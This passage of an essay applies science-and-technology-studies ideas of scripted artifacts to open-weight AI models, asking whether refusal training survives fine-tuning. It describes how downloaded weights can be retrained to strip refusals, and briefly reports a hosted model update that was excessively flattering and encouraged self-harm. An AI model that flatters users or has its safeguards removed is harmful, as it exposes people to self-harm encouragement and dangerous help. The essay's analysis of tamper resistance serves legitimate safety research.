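# Can norms be built into a released AI model the way designers script artifacts?

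## What is a scripted artifact, and what is a released AI model?

Designers often build expectations about how people should behave into the things they make. A heavy tag on a hotel key gets guests to hand the key in at the desk, and a spring shuts a door behind people who would have left it open. Sociologists, historians and philosophers in science and technology studies (STS), the study of how technology and society shape each other, have described such objects since the 1980s. They have terms for these built-in expectations and for the ways people avoid meeting them.

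AI developers face a similar problem when they publish a model for anyone to download. They have usually trained it to decline some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon, but anyone who has the files can train it further until it stops declining. Can a norm stay in a model under those conditions in anything like the way it stays in a door? Answering that requires some terms from both fields.

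### Scripts and their users

The idea of a script comes from the French sociologist Madeleine Akrich. In *Comment décrire les objets techniques?* (1987), she argued that whoever fixes the characteristics of an object also makes guesses about the world it will enter, including who will use it, how skilled they are, what they want, and how morality and the economy around them will develop. She developed the argument in English in a chapter for Bijker and Law's *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (1992). Putting such guesses into material form is *inscription*, and the result is a *script*. The comparison with film is deliberate, since a film script also specifies roles and a setting before any actor arrives.

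With simple tools one can read the script straight off the object. Akrich mentions an Angolan hoe with two handles, made for women who work with a child on their backs, and a digging stake that takes two people to drive into the ground, so that the tool presupposes a pair. What an object then demands of its user, or allows, or forbids, is its *prescription*. (Akrich also used the hyphenated "pre-scriptions" for the notices, contracts and advice that come with a device. A downloadable AI model has both kinds, a licence in words and trained habits of response.)

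A script is only a guess, because the *projected user* the designer had in mind may never appear, and the *real user* may lack the expected skills or have other plans. Akrich therefore thought it useless to study only the designer's intentions or only the users, and she went back and forth between them. She learned the value of this from a solar lighting kit in Africa, whose odd plugs meant nothing to her until she saw people struggling with them.

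Akrich called reading a script back out of an object *de-scription*. The word has caused some confusion because it sounds like undoing, and some later writers do use it for users who undo a script. Akrich and Bruno Latour had kept the two activities apart in their glossary for the Bijker and Law volume. There, de-scription is usually the analyst's job and the opposite of the engineer's inscription. For example, the analyst looks at a heavy hotel key and writes down the instruction that its weight replaces, something like "do not forget to bring the key back". Users *subscribe* when they go along with what the object prescribes, and trying to extract themselves from it is *de-inscription*. Mattozzi (2019), writing about a Philippe Starck juice squeezer, still uses de-scription in the analyst's sense. In this usage, a person who retrains a model to stop refusing requests is de-inscribing it,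 and a researcher who works out from the episode what the developer had assumed is de-scribing it.

Akrich and Latour argue that while everybody complies, nobody can tell the prescription from the compliance, so there is nothing to describe. To see the difference, an analyst needs a breakdown, an unfamiliar setting, or a deliberate breach. In AI, experiments in which researchers try to remove a model's safeguards are deliberate breaches, and they are the source of much of what is known about how firmly a norm is embedded in a model.

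### The door-closer

Latour (1992), in *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, explained how duties move between people and things through the example of a door at La Halle aux Cuirs, a building in the north of Paris that housed a centre for the history of science. People need a hole in the wall to get in, but a hole also lets in the cold. A hinged door solves most of this problem, since pushing it takes much less work than knocking down a wall and rebuilding it, but someone still has to shut it, and visitors forget.

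To keep a door closed, one can try to train every visitor to shut it, hire a porter so that only one person needs to be disciplined, or fit an automatic closer, a spring with or without a hydraulic piston. The task is the same in each case, but somebody or something else performs it. Latour calls this handing over *delegation*, and it can go from people to things or back to people. He suggests working out what a thing does by imagining what people would have to do if it were not there.

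An employer has to pay and supervise the porter every day, and a porter who has been reliable for two months can still fail on the sixty-second day. A hinge or a closer, by contrast, requires nearly all of the effort at installation and only oil afterwards.

Latour calls what such a mechanism does its *program of action*, meaning the written instructions that could replace it. The door closer's program is roughly "if someone has gone through, shut the door." Whatever conflicts with the program is an *antiprogram*, such as a visitor's habit of walking on without shutting the door, or a furniture mover's need for the door to stay open. Which counts as the program depends on whose purposes the analyst starts from, and to the mover, the closer is the obstacle. This matters for AI models because some of the people who remove a model's refusal regard the refusal as the defect.

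The door closer also requires certain behavior from people. A strong spring slams the door, so people who know the building keep their distance from one another and strangers get bloody noses. A hydraulic closer is gentler, but users have to push hard enough to store the energy that will shut the door. Latour's grandmother and small nephews could not get through without help, and anyone carrying parcels struggled too. The engineers need not have intended to exclude these people. Their projected user was an able-bodied adult with free hands, but the real users were more varied.

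They also had remedies. People block the closer's arm, or hold the door with a foot, or wedge it with a carpet. And mechanisms fail: Latour's essay starts from a handwritten note on the door, one freezing February day, announcing that the closer was on strike and asking people for God's sake to keep the door shut. The task had gone back to the humans. (When he came by, the door was open.)

Latour draws a more provocative conclusion, that sociologists should count such mechanisms among society's members and treat human and nonhuman actors alike. The idea of delegation is useful even if one doubts this. It applies whenever a mechanism performs a task that people used to perform and changes how people behave.

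### Weights, and who holds them

A language model consists mainly of a very large collection of numbers, its *weights*, which the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines as the parameters that determine how the model generates its outputs. Developers set these numbers by training the model in stages, and the order of the stages matters for what follows.

In *pretraining*, a model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its weights change until it predicts text well. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. *Fine-tuning* trains the finished model further, changing the same weights with a much smaller set of data. *Refusal training* comes after pretraining and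 uses examples and feedback to teach the model to decline certain requests, so the model may already contain the knowledge in question. A developer who doesn't want the model to have that knowledge at all can use *pretraining data filtering*, which removes the material before pretraining so that the model never learns it, or *unlearning*, which trains a model to lose something it has already learned. Refusal training, data filtering and unlearning are all *safeguards*, meaning measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful acts.

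Most people use *hosted models*. The weights stay on the provider's servers, and users reach the model through an app or programming interface. An *open-weight model* has weights that anyone can download. News reports often call such models "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most of these releases leave out the training data and training pipeline, so "open-weight" is more accurate.

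Besides refusal training, the provider of a hosted model can filter inputs and outputs, check who its customers are, watch for patterns of abuse and close accounts. These additional controls don't constrain someone who has downloaded the weights. Filters are separate programs that run alongside the weights, and Casper and colleagues call them trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. The holder can also fine-tune the model, edit its weights directly and pass on copies, changed or unchanged, without anyone upstream seeing it.

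The developer also cannot take back a model once its weights are released. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then went back to the earlier version after outside testers found the update excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI gave up that option with gpt-oss-120b when it released the weights. The model has had more than three million downloads a month from one platform, and OpenAI has no reliable way to stop people from using the copies. A developer can publish a corrected version, but as Tse and colleagues note, the correction only helps where downstream developers choose to adopt it.

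Two things blur this contrast. First, some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model through the provider's own interface. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that limits on downloads therefore leave the underlying weakness to fine-tuning untouched. The point is fair, but the provider can still inspect these fine-tuning jobs or stop offering them. Second, Tse and colleagues observe that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes a great deal of computing power and skill, so in practice only well-resourced people can alter them.

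Latour describes a door that can be kept shut by a mechanical closer or a human porter. A hosted model has the equivalent of both, because norms are built into it and its provider can monitor its use at all hours and call in engineers when needed. An open-weight model has only the built-in norms, and each user who downloads it has a complete copy.

### Two norms

When developers train a model to refuse, two easily confused norms are involved. The *model norm* is that the model should decline the request, and the *user norm* is that a person should not use the model for that purpose. Apart from avoiding embarrassment, developers mostly care about the user norm. A paragraph of chemistry on a screen injures nobody unless someone acts on it. Developers use the model as a delegate to try to prevent that, much as a building manager uses a door closer to stop people from letting the heat out.

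Either norm can fail while the other holds. If a model refuses a request and the person finds the same material in a library, the model norm has held but the user norm has failed. Tse and colleagues list vulnerability research among the good uses of open-weight models, because defenders can adapt a model and run it on their own machines. Suppose a security team's model refuses to analyse attack code, and the team retrains it to do so. The model norm is gone, but the team has done nothing that the developer set out to prevent. Before the retraining, the model's refusal shut the team out unintentionally, just as the mechanism in Latour's example shut out the grandmother.

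A developer can also state the user norm directly to people, in a licence or an acceptable use policy, without training anything into the model. The provider of a hosted model can enforce such a policy by cutting off users who break it. A developer who releases open weights can still set a policy but can't cut off access to the model, so enforcement has to come from elsewhere, such as a court or the platform that distributes the files.

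This affects how to interpret experiments. If researchers retrain a model and it then answers questions it used to decline, they have measured the loss of the model norm. How much harm follows is a separate question that depends on who retrains models, why, and whether the answers give them anything they could not have got otherwise.

### A working test

No published study seems to have analysed altering a model's weights as undoing a script, though there is related work. *Insights from Social Shaping Theory* (2024) examines how students in a programming course adopted or rejected language models in ways that designers may not have intended. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) applies affordance theory, an account of how objects make actions easier or harder, to a company's safety policy. Neither addresses altered weights, since the students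 used unmodified models and the second paper analyses a document. Applying Akrich's and Latour's terms to weights therefore appears to be new, and it relies on an analogy that may not hold in every respect.

| Term | Door-closer | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Visitors have free hands and enough strength to push | Users put requests in words, accept a refusal and leave the weights alone |
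| Inscription | Choosing and fitting the spring and piston | Refusal training, or filtering the pretraining data |
| Prescription | Push hard, then move on | Drop the request, rephrase it or look elsewhere |
| Delegation | A mechanism shuts the door in place of visitors | Trained weights turn requests away in place of the developer's staff |
| De-inscription | Wedging the door, blocking the arm | Fine-tuning the refusals away |
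| De-scription | Writing out the instructions that the closer replaces | Working out, from how people alter a model, what its developer assumed |

Permanence is the wrong standard for judging whether a norm is "built in", because by that standard neither doors nor models would have any built-in norms to compare. Anyone can stop a door-closer from shutting a door with a folded piece of cardboard. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most hope to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous".

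A graded test is more useful: **a norm is built in to the degree that it shapes use after release without the designer present, and that undoing it costs more than users will pay.**

STS has a precedent for measuring strength by effort. *Social shaping of information infrastructure* (Monteiro and Hanseth 2018, written in the 1990s) measures the power of an inscription by how much effort it takes to oppose it. Monteiro and Hanseth retell Latour's story of a hotel manager who put up a sign asking guests to leave their keys, then posted a doorkeeper, and then attached a metal knob to the key and made it heavier until guests complied. In their view, one can find out how strong an inscription has to be only by trying. Akrich made a similar point about "differential resistance" when she compared her lighting kit with an ordinary generator. People could take either arrangement apart, but the generator's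 would need far more effort.

The condition about the designer's absence keeps hosted models from counting as scripted artifacts too easily. If a hosted model reliably declines a request, the reason may be its training, a filter, or an employee's decision to close an account. Only the training would still affect the model's behavior after someone downloaded it.

The effort needed to override a built-in norm is hard to assess because it matters only relative to what a particular user wants. Wedging a door open against its closer takes no real effort, but hardly anyone does it because most people passing through are content for the door to shut. Movers, who need it open, wedge it at once. Latour mentions in a footnote that students at a French business school went on strike for five days to get a door-closer because their cafeteria was freezing. If a closer stays in use in that cafeteria, that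 is very little evidence of how well it would resist someone who wanted the door open. Similarly, if many people download a model and leave its refusals unchanged, that is little evidence of how the refusals would hold up against somebody who wants to remove them.

For models, researchers speak of *tamper resistance*, meaning how well a safeguard survives deliberate or accidental changes to the model. They usually measure it by the amount of training needed to remove the safeguard. But a user may also need to find hardware and expertise, and the altered model may perform worse. Users who want an altered model don't have to alter it themselves, though. Tse and colleagues warn that a single maliciously fine-tuned version can reach a large number of people. A wedge holds open only one door, but an altered model is a file that can be copied, so everyone after the first person may only need to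 download it and have a machine to run it on.

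## When have designers' scripts held, and when have users undone them?

Designers who expect people to interfere with an object can try to prevent it through the design. The French makers of the solar lighting kit that Akrich followed did this thoroughly. The kit consisted of a photovoltaic panel, batteries, and fluorescent tubes. The makers chose sealed batteries so that poor maintenance couldn't shorten the system's life. They fixed the length of the cables, because long cables waste current, and joined the parts with non-standard plugs. They left out a separate light switch because it would have given people access to the circuit.

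These choices all had an engineering justification, but they caused problems for users. A lamp like this belongs high up in the middle of a room, where it is hard to reach to turn off. Users already knew ordinary batteries, so they first asked when to add water. Outside the capitals, shops stocked neither the tubes nor the batteries. Calling an electrician was also risky, because the kit ran on direct current, which has a positive and a negative pole, and local electricians had trained on alternating current, where they could ignore the difference. Nobody had marked the poles, and one wrong connection could permanently ruin the installation.

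The makers could inconvenience users because their paying customer was the AFME, a French government agency for renewable energy. The agency gave the kits to developing countries and hoped to help French solar manufacturers create a market. The manufacturers had to show the agency that the kit worked, and the agency had to show the same to the countries that received it. Manufacturers blamed disappointing results on misuse, while the users' spokesmen blamed the design.

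The script held in a narrow sense, since the plugs and seals kept people out of the kit, including everyone who might have repaired, sold or extended it. The Zimbabwe bush pump took the opposite approach and let villagers mend and adapt it. Akrich writes that features meant to restrict the kit's users ended up repelling them. A test of a built-in norm should therefore cover whether the norm shapes use as well as whether it survives, because people who can't alter an object can still stop using it.

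### The installer's fuse

The makers also used the odd plugs because they did not fully trust the regulator. Solar systems with batteries usually have one, because a battery that runs too low wears out early and one that overcharges can damage the panel. The regulator disconnects the panel when the charge rises above one level and disconnects the lamps or television when it falls below another. It restores the supply only once the battery has recovered past a third level. Manufacturers could instead have given people a gauge and let them plan their own consumption, but according to Akrich they never did, because they doubted that users would restrain themselves.

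There is no simple way to measure the charge in a battery, so the regulator goes by voltage, which is only a rough guide. This gave users grounds to dispute its decisions. The kit's makers feared such disputes, which was one reason they made everything around the regulator so rigid.

Disputes arose in French Polynesia when the regulator cut the power while customers were watching television, and they telephoned the installer. Tired of spending his evenings on repairs, he wired a second, fused circuit around the regulator so that customers could restore the power themselves and leave him alone until morning. Customers needed no electrical skill to get the regulator bypassed, because they could complain to someone who had it.

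Akrich interprets the fuse as a guilty plea. By fitting it, the installer accepted both that the battery needed protection and that his customers had a fair complaint. The fuse only partly undid the script, because the regulator stayed in place and still worked until somebody overrode it. The installer was also on the supplier's side, and a designer might have counted on him to defend the script.

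### Meters, plots and bills

The Polynesian customers succeeded because, once the installer gave in, nobody was left to defend the regulator. Monteiro and Hanseth argue more generally that an inscription's strength depends on the whole arrangement of people, rules and things around the object. Following the sociologist Michel Callon, they call such an arrangement irreversible to the extent that people can no longer go back to the alternatives and that later decisions build on it. When one inscription is too weak, designers add others.

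Monteiro and Hanseth's own example comes from Norwegian health care. Pharmacies wanted every electronic prescription to carry the six-digit drug number that their stock systems used. Nobody objected, but general practitioners' indifference was enough to threaten the script. They had no use for the number and no list in which to find it, and a blank field in a form was unlikely to make them look it up. So the project turned to offering them something in return, such as prices and drug information inside their own record systems. This required the cooperation of software vendors and of two organisations that had not been part of the project. Monteiro and Hanseth also suggest that unintended uses may become more likely as the distance between designers and users grows. If so, that is a problem for developers who release models for strangers to download.

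The power grid in Côte d'Ivoire in the 1980s had far more support. The authorities electrified a settlement only if it had a plan dividing the land into private plots and public space, because the lines could cross only public space. Before this, village elders had allocated land that the village held in common. The electricity company, EECI, connected only solidly built houses, partly for safety and partly because a solid house suggested an occupant who could pay. In newly created communes, the electricity bill also became the means of collecting local taxes. The meter served as a record of the contract between the company and an individual household.

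People still cheated. In 1985 EECI's magazine reported that in Abobo, a working-class suburb of Abidjan with 66,854 subscribers, the share of supplied energy that went unbilled had nearly doubled in a year, from 7 to 13 percent. EECI took any such rise as a sign of illegal connections, corrupt employees or doctored meters, and it sent in crews. EECI could tell from the figure that something was wrong in the district, but not which households were responsible.

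The crews also replaced a type known as the "Russian" meter, which people could stop with a few taps. They didn't penalise the owners, because nobody could tell whether such a meter had stopped because of fraud or a fault. The company kept the contract that these meters represented.

The script therefore held only in a relative sense. EECI still billed for 87 percent of the power it sent to a district with a reputation for cheating, and it noticed the loss within a year. It also had a kind of support that the makers of the lighting kit lacked. Either the kit's makers or its users could be blamed, whereas Akrich could hardly imagine a plausible argument that would justify an illegal connection and blame the electricity company.

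### The car that would not start

Latour opens his essay on the door-closer with a story about deciding, one morning in a bad mood, to drive without his seat belt. A red light flashes and an alarm sounds, and he gives in after twenty seconds. He then imagines an engineer who links the ignition to a sensor in the belt. He has his mechanic undo the link, and the engineers respond with a belt that straps the driver in as the door closes, from which Latour says "there is no escape".

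American drivers had already had a similar experience with seat belts, as the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) recounts. From 1972 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, let manufacturers install a seat belt buzzer and warning light instead of automatic crash protection, and most did. Drivers silenced the buzzer by leaving the belt buckled behind them or tying a knot in it. NHTSA then required an ignition interlock on all 1974 models. The engine would start only if the driver was seated and had latched the belt or pulled it out more than four inches. The interlock also checked the order of these actions, so keeping the belt permanently buckled no longer worked.

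At first the interlock had a large effect. NHTSA's observers in 19 cities found belts in use in about 28 percent of 1973 cars, which had only the buzzer and light, and in 67 percent of 1974 cars. An independent study by Robertson, based on 138 sites in six metropolitan areas, found 28 and 59 percent. Among 1972 cars, he found 25 percent belt use with the buzzer and 23 percent without any reminder, so the buzzer had almost no effect. Because he compared cars on the same roads during the same period, the interlock is the most likely cause of the increase.

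The gain then shrank as owners disconnected the interlock or found ways around it. It is unclear how many did so; the Transportation Research Board says only "many motorists". In the surveys, between 33 and 41 percent of drivers in interlock cars were not wearing belts, although the designers had meant the cars not to start unless the driver was belted. Some of these drivers had presumably been to a mechanic like Latour's. Others may have unbuckled after starting and put up with the alarm, so the figure is only a rough guide to how many interlocks were disconnected.

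Before the rule, NHTSA had evidence that drivers might disconnect the system. In a study of rental cars that it paid for, a third of the drivers said they would do so in a car of their own. The same study greatly overstated the buzzer's effect. Belt use was about 50 percent in rental cars with a buzzer and 23 percent in those without, but a separate study of privately owned cars did not find this difference. Part of the explanation is that people are less inclined to tamper with a car they have to give back. In this respect a rental car is more like a hosted model than an open-weight one, and results from one kind of ownership may not carry over to the other.

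The interlock also bothered people who had no objection to belts, because they had to buckle up even to let the engine idle or move the car a few feet. Congress soon prohibited NHTSA from requiring interlocks or continuous buzzers, and the agency fell back on a light and chime lasting four to eight seconds. In a test on rental cars at the Phoenix airport, 13.1 percent of drivers with the new reminder wore belts, compared with 12.8 percent of drivers with no reminder.

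Even the automatic belt in Latour's story could be undone, because American versions had to include an easy disconnect. General Motors attached one such belt to the car door so that it would swing into place by itself, but nearly everyone unlatched it to get out and buckled it by hand like an ordinary belt. Belt use still rose, so drivers had bypassed the mechanism but kept the behaviour it was meant to produce. The reverse happens when someone leaves the cap off a bottle of pills, because the mechanism is intact but no longer does its job.

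Laws finally got most Americans to wear seat belts. By 1992, state belt laws covered 93 percent of the population, and by the time of *Buckling Up* about 75 percent of people wore belts. The Transportation Research Board credits most of the gains of the 1990s to stronger laws and well-publicised enforcement. In states where police could stop a car for an unfastened belt alone, 80 percent of people wore one, compared with 69 percent in the other states. Police officers were now doing the job that NHTSA had delegated to a switch in 1973.

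### Half a million pickups

A law against undoing a script doesn't always help much, as diesel pickups show. Modern diesels have filters and catalysts that clean the exhaust, and software that manages them. US law prohibits anyone from removing these controls and companies from selling parts and programs that defeat them, but there is still a large trade in those parts and programs.

The best-known figure comes from the EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020), in which the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that 557,478 pickups had lost all their emission controls between 2009 and 2019. That was about 15 percent of the diesel pickups in the size classes studied from model year 2003 onwards. The agency didn't inspect trucks to get this number. Investigators went through the sales records of 26 companies and counted one truck for each "delete tune", the software that lets an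 engine run without its controls. They could do so because the sellers typically locked each tune to a single vehicle. (The people who sold a way around one script had evidently needed a script of their own.)

Sales records confirmed 352,109 trucks, or 9 percent of the same fleet. Investigators extrapolated the rest from distributors whose market share they had to guess. But the count leaves out twelve product lines without sales data and trucks with only some of the controls disabled, and the EPA warns that it is not an estimate of how common tampering is nationally. In the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Report Overview with Seth Gerhart*, an analyst from the office says that no one really knows the true rate, and passes on one staff member's guess that it could reach 40 percent of all diesel trucks.

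Owners remove the controls to save money and time on maintenance, to get more power or better fuel economy, or to customise the truck. Worn-out equipment can't fully explain the removals, since about half of the trucks were no more than three years old at the time. The driver notices no drawback, and a delete tune also suppresses the "check engine" light. But in the EPA's tests the truck emits 30 to 300 times as much nitrogen oxide as before, which harms the people who breathe the exhaust.

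Owners also don't need any skill. One seller disabled the software remotely, from home, for up to $4,500 a truck, according to Reichley (2026), in *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel ‘defeat devices’ raise pollution concern*. The maximum civil penalty for an individual who tampered with a vehicle was $4,819 in 2020, so an owner paying the top price spent nearly as much on the removal as the largest fine would have been. But the owner stood a good chance of never being fined, because federal enforcers concentrated on manufacturers, sellers and workshops. The EPA Office of Inspector General notes that the agency can't take an altered truck off the road. States might be able to, but their laws and programmes differ widely.

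Federal enforcement has since become much weaker. Prosecutors still brought new criminal cases in 2025, but in November of that year President Trump pardoned a Wyoming mechanic who had served seven months in prison. In January 2026 the Justice Department told prosecutors to drop all pending criminal cases over defeat devices. CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating* reported that there were more than a dozen such cases, along with over 20 investigations, and that the EPA's head of enforcement had ended criminal investigations into tampering with the software. The department argued that the Clean Air Act makes such tampering only a civil offence, but career lawyers at the EPA rejected that reading.

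In July 2026 Trump pardoned nine more people. Their cases ranged from 13 trucks at one man's logistics company to the sale or installation of more than 250,000 devices, as Guillén reported in *Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics* (2026). Civil penalties remain. Fleet Maintenance's *DOJ won't pursue jail time for diesel deleting* lists them as $45,268 for each tampered engine and $4,527 for each device sold.

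The government may also remove part of the script. Many diesels need exhaust fluid for their catalysts, and software cuts the engine's power if the fluid runs out. Like the seat-belt interlock, this "derate" makes the vehicle work badly until the driver does what is required. In July 2026 the EPA proposed to end it, and said that the changes to its truck rules could save truckers $12 billion, according to Cawthon (2026), in *EPA proposes ending DEF derates, easing heavy-duty truck requirements*. Environmental groups objected. In *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), NRDC and seven other organisations call derates the main means of securing compliance and argue that tampering will increase without them. They estimate that if 2 percent of heavy-duty vehicles ran without the fluid, total nitrogen oxide emissions from heavy-duty vehicles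 between 2027 and 2055 could be up to 38 percent higher. The EPA was still reviewing the proposal in mid-November, according to Clark (2026), in *What fleets need to know about EPA’s proposed 2027 NOx rule changes*.

### A cap that mostly works

Child-resistant medicine caps have worked better. The United States began requiring them in the early 1970s, and the usual version opens only if the user pushes down while turning. The economist Gregory Rodgers studied about two decades of deaths among young children from prescription medicines and concluded in 1996 that the packaging had substantially reduced the number of deaths.

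In 1984 W. Kip Viscusi, also an economist, had found no clear benefit in the figures for aspirin poisoning. He pointed out that many children had got at the pills because an adult had left a safety cap off. Some people find the caps hard to open and stop closing them. Viscusi also suspected that the caps made parents feel safe leaving medicines within reach. The two studies can both be right, since one covers deaths from prescription drugs and the other covers poisonings from common painkillers over a shorter period. If so, the caps saved lives despite a good deal of de-inscription.

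The caps work partly because they are meant to stop small children, who can't hire a mechanic or order a device to get around them, and the adults who have to put up with the caps generally want children kept out. Regulators' tests also require that most children in a panel fail to open a package and that most adults succeed. A patient who can't manage the cap may ask the pharmacist for an ordinary one, which gives people with a good reason a legitimate alternative to defeating the cap or leaving it off.

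### Five conditions

The seven cases suggest five conditions that affect whether a script lasts: the cost and skill needed to remove it, how much users want it gone, whether anyone can detect the removal, whether other institutions support the script, and how heavily it burdens people who comply. But seven selected cases can't prove a rule. Three come from a single essay by Akrich, who was looking for situations in which objects and users didn't fit, and all seven were included because somebody thought them worth writing about. The many scripts that everyone follows without noticing are rarely recorded.

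The difficulty of undoing a script is easy to misjudge, because it depends on the easiest route open to users, who may not have to do the work themselves. Reprogramming a diesel engine takes a specialist, but owners could buy the result. The Polynesian customers got their modification by complaining. Once someone sells the removal of a script, users can pay for it instead of learning how to do it, and where they can copy the altered thing, as they can with a model, they may not have to pay at all.

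Users' motives vary more than designers tend to assume. The Norwegian doctors had nothing against the drug number and would have defeated it by neglect. Truck owners wanted money and more engine power, and half of them acted while the truck was nearly new. A safeguard strong enough against indifference may be far too weak against people who stand to gain a few thousand dollars.

Detection worked in Abobo because all the electricity passed through a network that the company could measure at both ends. Police can see an unfastened belt from the roadside. An altered truck shows no sign except its exhaust, and the EPA had to count the trucks from invoices. Open-weight models are even harder to monitor, since the developer receives neither a meter reading nor a sales record when somebody retrains a copy at home.

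Institutional support can make up for a weak mechanism, as belt laws did after the interlock failed. It can also disappear while the mechanism stays the same, as it did in January 2026, when removing a diesel pickup's emission controls suddenly became less risky. Nobody yet knows whether tampering has risen as a result. If it has, the diesel case will be better evidence for this condition than any of the others, because enforcement changed while the trucks stayed the same.

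Designers may overlook the burden on compliant users more often than any other condition, because it takes effect slowly and through people other than those the device is meant to restrain. The seat-belt interlock more than doubled belt use, but it also annoyed many drivers who would have buckled up anyway. Truckers who keep their diesel exhaust fluid topped up can still lose engine power to a faulty sensor. These people accept the norm but can turn against the device, and in a democracy they can get rid of it for everyone at once, including the people it was restraining.

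## What does refusal training write into a model?

To make a model decline certain requests, developers describe the behaviour they want, collect examples of it, and run a training procedure that adjusts the model's weights until its replies resemble the examples. Unlike the engineers who designed the seat-belt interlock, who could point to the switch that made it work, developers have no such part to specify, because nobody can work out by hand which of a model's billions of weights to change, or by how much.

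### From a policy to examples

The description is often a document called a model specification. Developers around the world have begun to publish these, but *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) finds little independent guidance on how to write one. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which users can't override, from defaults, which they can. A hard rule forbids helping someone make a bomb. The specification also limits refusals. If a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write one without first questioning the ethics of the business.

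OpenAI calls the document "an interface, not an implementation" and says that its models don't yet fully follow it. Some causes are mundane, such as training that lags behind the latest revision. A more troubling cause is that a model can give the right replies in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in situations that training didn't cover.

Outsiders can follow a policy further in Apertus, a Swiss model, because its developers published their training methods and data along with the weights. According to *Apertus* (2025), they wrote a charter of eleven articles, and the fourth covers preventing harm and refusing harmful requests. They then surveyed 163 Swiss residents, and 91.3 percent of those who passed an attention check said chatbots should always follow that article.

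For controversial topics, the developers trained on the charter by giving its text to another language model, Qwen3-32B, and having that model score possible replies from 1 to 9. For all other topics, they used a ready-made scoring model, which another group had trained on 26 million human and AI judgements about which of two replies was better. Part of the training therefore followed a different standard from the one the people in the survey had endorsed.

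Refusals also make up a small part of what such a model learns after pretraining. For the later Apertus 1.5, *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) counts about 16,000 refusal-style examples among 3.7 million text conversations, or less than half a percent. The same collection has 46,078 examples in varieties of Romansh, a language of south-eastern Switzerland. Only the smaller of the two released models went through a stage in which a judge model commented on its replies based on the charter.

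After learning from example conversations, a model usually learns from preferences between replies. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) shows how developers can get these preferences from the model's own answers. The researchers sampled three answers to each harmful request. When these included both a refusal and an unsafe answer, they marked the refusal as preferred over the unsafe answer. They also mixed ordinary requests into the training examples, because otherwise nearly every short request would have come with a refusal, and the model could easily have learned to refuse short requests.

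### From preferences to weights

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) is a widely used way of training on such pairs. It comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It reduces a whole collection of pairs to one number, the *loss*, and training changes the weights so as to make the loss smaller:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g_\theta(x_i, r_i) - g_\theta(x_i, a_i)\,]\big)$$

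$$g_\theta(x, y) = \log p_\theta(y\mid x) - \log p_0(y\mid x)$$

- $x_i$ is the request in the $i$-th pair, $r_i$ the preferred reply (here a refusal) and $a_i$ the rejected reply (here an answer that complies).
- $N$ is the number of pairs, so the sum divided by $N$ is an average over the whole collection.
- $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with those weights gives reply $y$ to request $x$.
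- $p_0$ is the same probability in a frozen copy of the model, made before this stage of training.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that the developer chooses. A larger value keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.
- $\log$ is the natural logarithm, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

$g_\theta$ is the logarithm of how many times more likely a reply has become since the developer froze a copy of the model. The loss falls as $g_\theta$ for the refusal rises relative to $g_\theta$ for the answer.

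Older methods first train a separate *reward model* to predict which replies people prefer, then train the language model to earn high rewards without moving too far from a frozen copy of the original model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that DPO pursues the same goal without a separate reward model.

Suppose a toy model can give only two replies to a request, a refusal and an answer, and has a single weight, equal to the logarithm of the odds of refusing. At first it refuses 20 percent of the time, so the odds are 1 to 4 and the weight is $\log 0.25$, or about −1.39. With $\beta = 1$ and a step size of 1, each update raises the weight by $\sigma(-d)$, where $d$ is the distance the weight has already moved.

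| Update | Change in weight | Weight | Chance of refusing | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | −1.39 | 20% | 0.69 |
| 1 | +0.50 | −0.89 | 29% | 0.47 |
| 2 | +0.38 | −0.51 | 38% | 0.35 |
| 3 | +0.29 | −0.22 | 45% | 0.27 |
| 4 | +0.24 | 0.02 | 51% | 0.22 |

The changes get smaller because a pair counts for less once training has raised the refusal's probability relative to the other reply's. Real models, unlike the toy, have a practically endless choice of replies. DPO compares only two, so training can make both less likely and some third reply more likely. *Apertus* mentions this drawback as one reason for using a related method that works from absolute scores.

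### What the formula leaves out

Harm, the user and the reason to decline enter training only through the choice of reply pairs, because the formula has no term for them. The same formula would favour any reply that somebody had marked as better.

The refusal-training loss also has no term for what happens to the model afterwards. Someone who fine-tunes a released model uses their own loss. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) gives the ordinary form of this loss, which depends only on how likely the model is to produce the replies in the new data. Fine-tuning starts from the developer's weights, but nothing in this loss rewards staying near them.

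If the toy model is then trained on data that contain the answer instead of the refusal, four ordinary updates with the same step size lower its chance of refusing from 51 percent to 38, 30, 24 and then 20 percent, where it began. The toy model has a single weight that can only go up or down, so this result doesn't show how much training it takes to reverse a real model. But a real developer's loss, like the toy model's, doesn't measure how well refusals survive retraining. Two sets of weights that give the same probabilities get the same loss, even if one would lose its refusals after a few minutes of retraining and the other would keep them for weeks. A developer who minimises this loss therefore has no reason to end up with the more durable set.

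### The first few words

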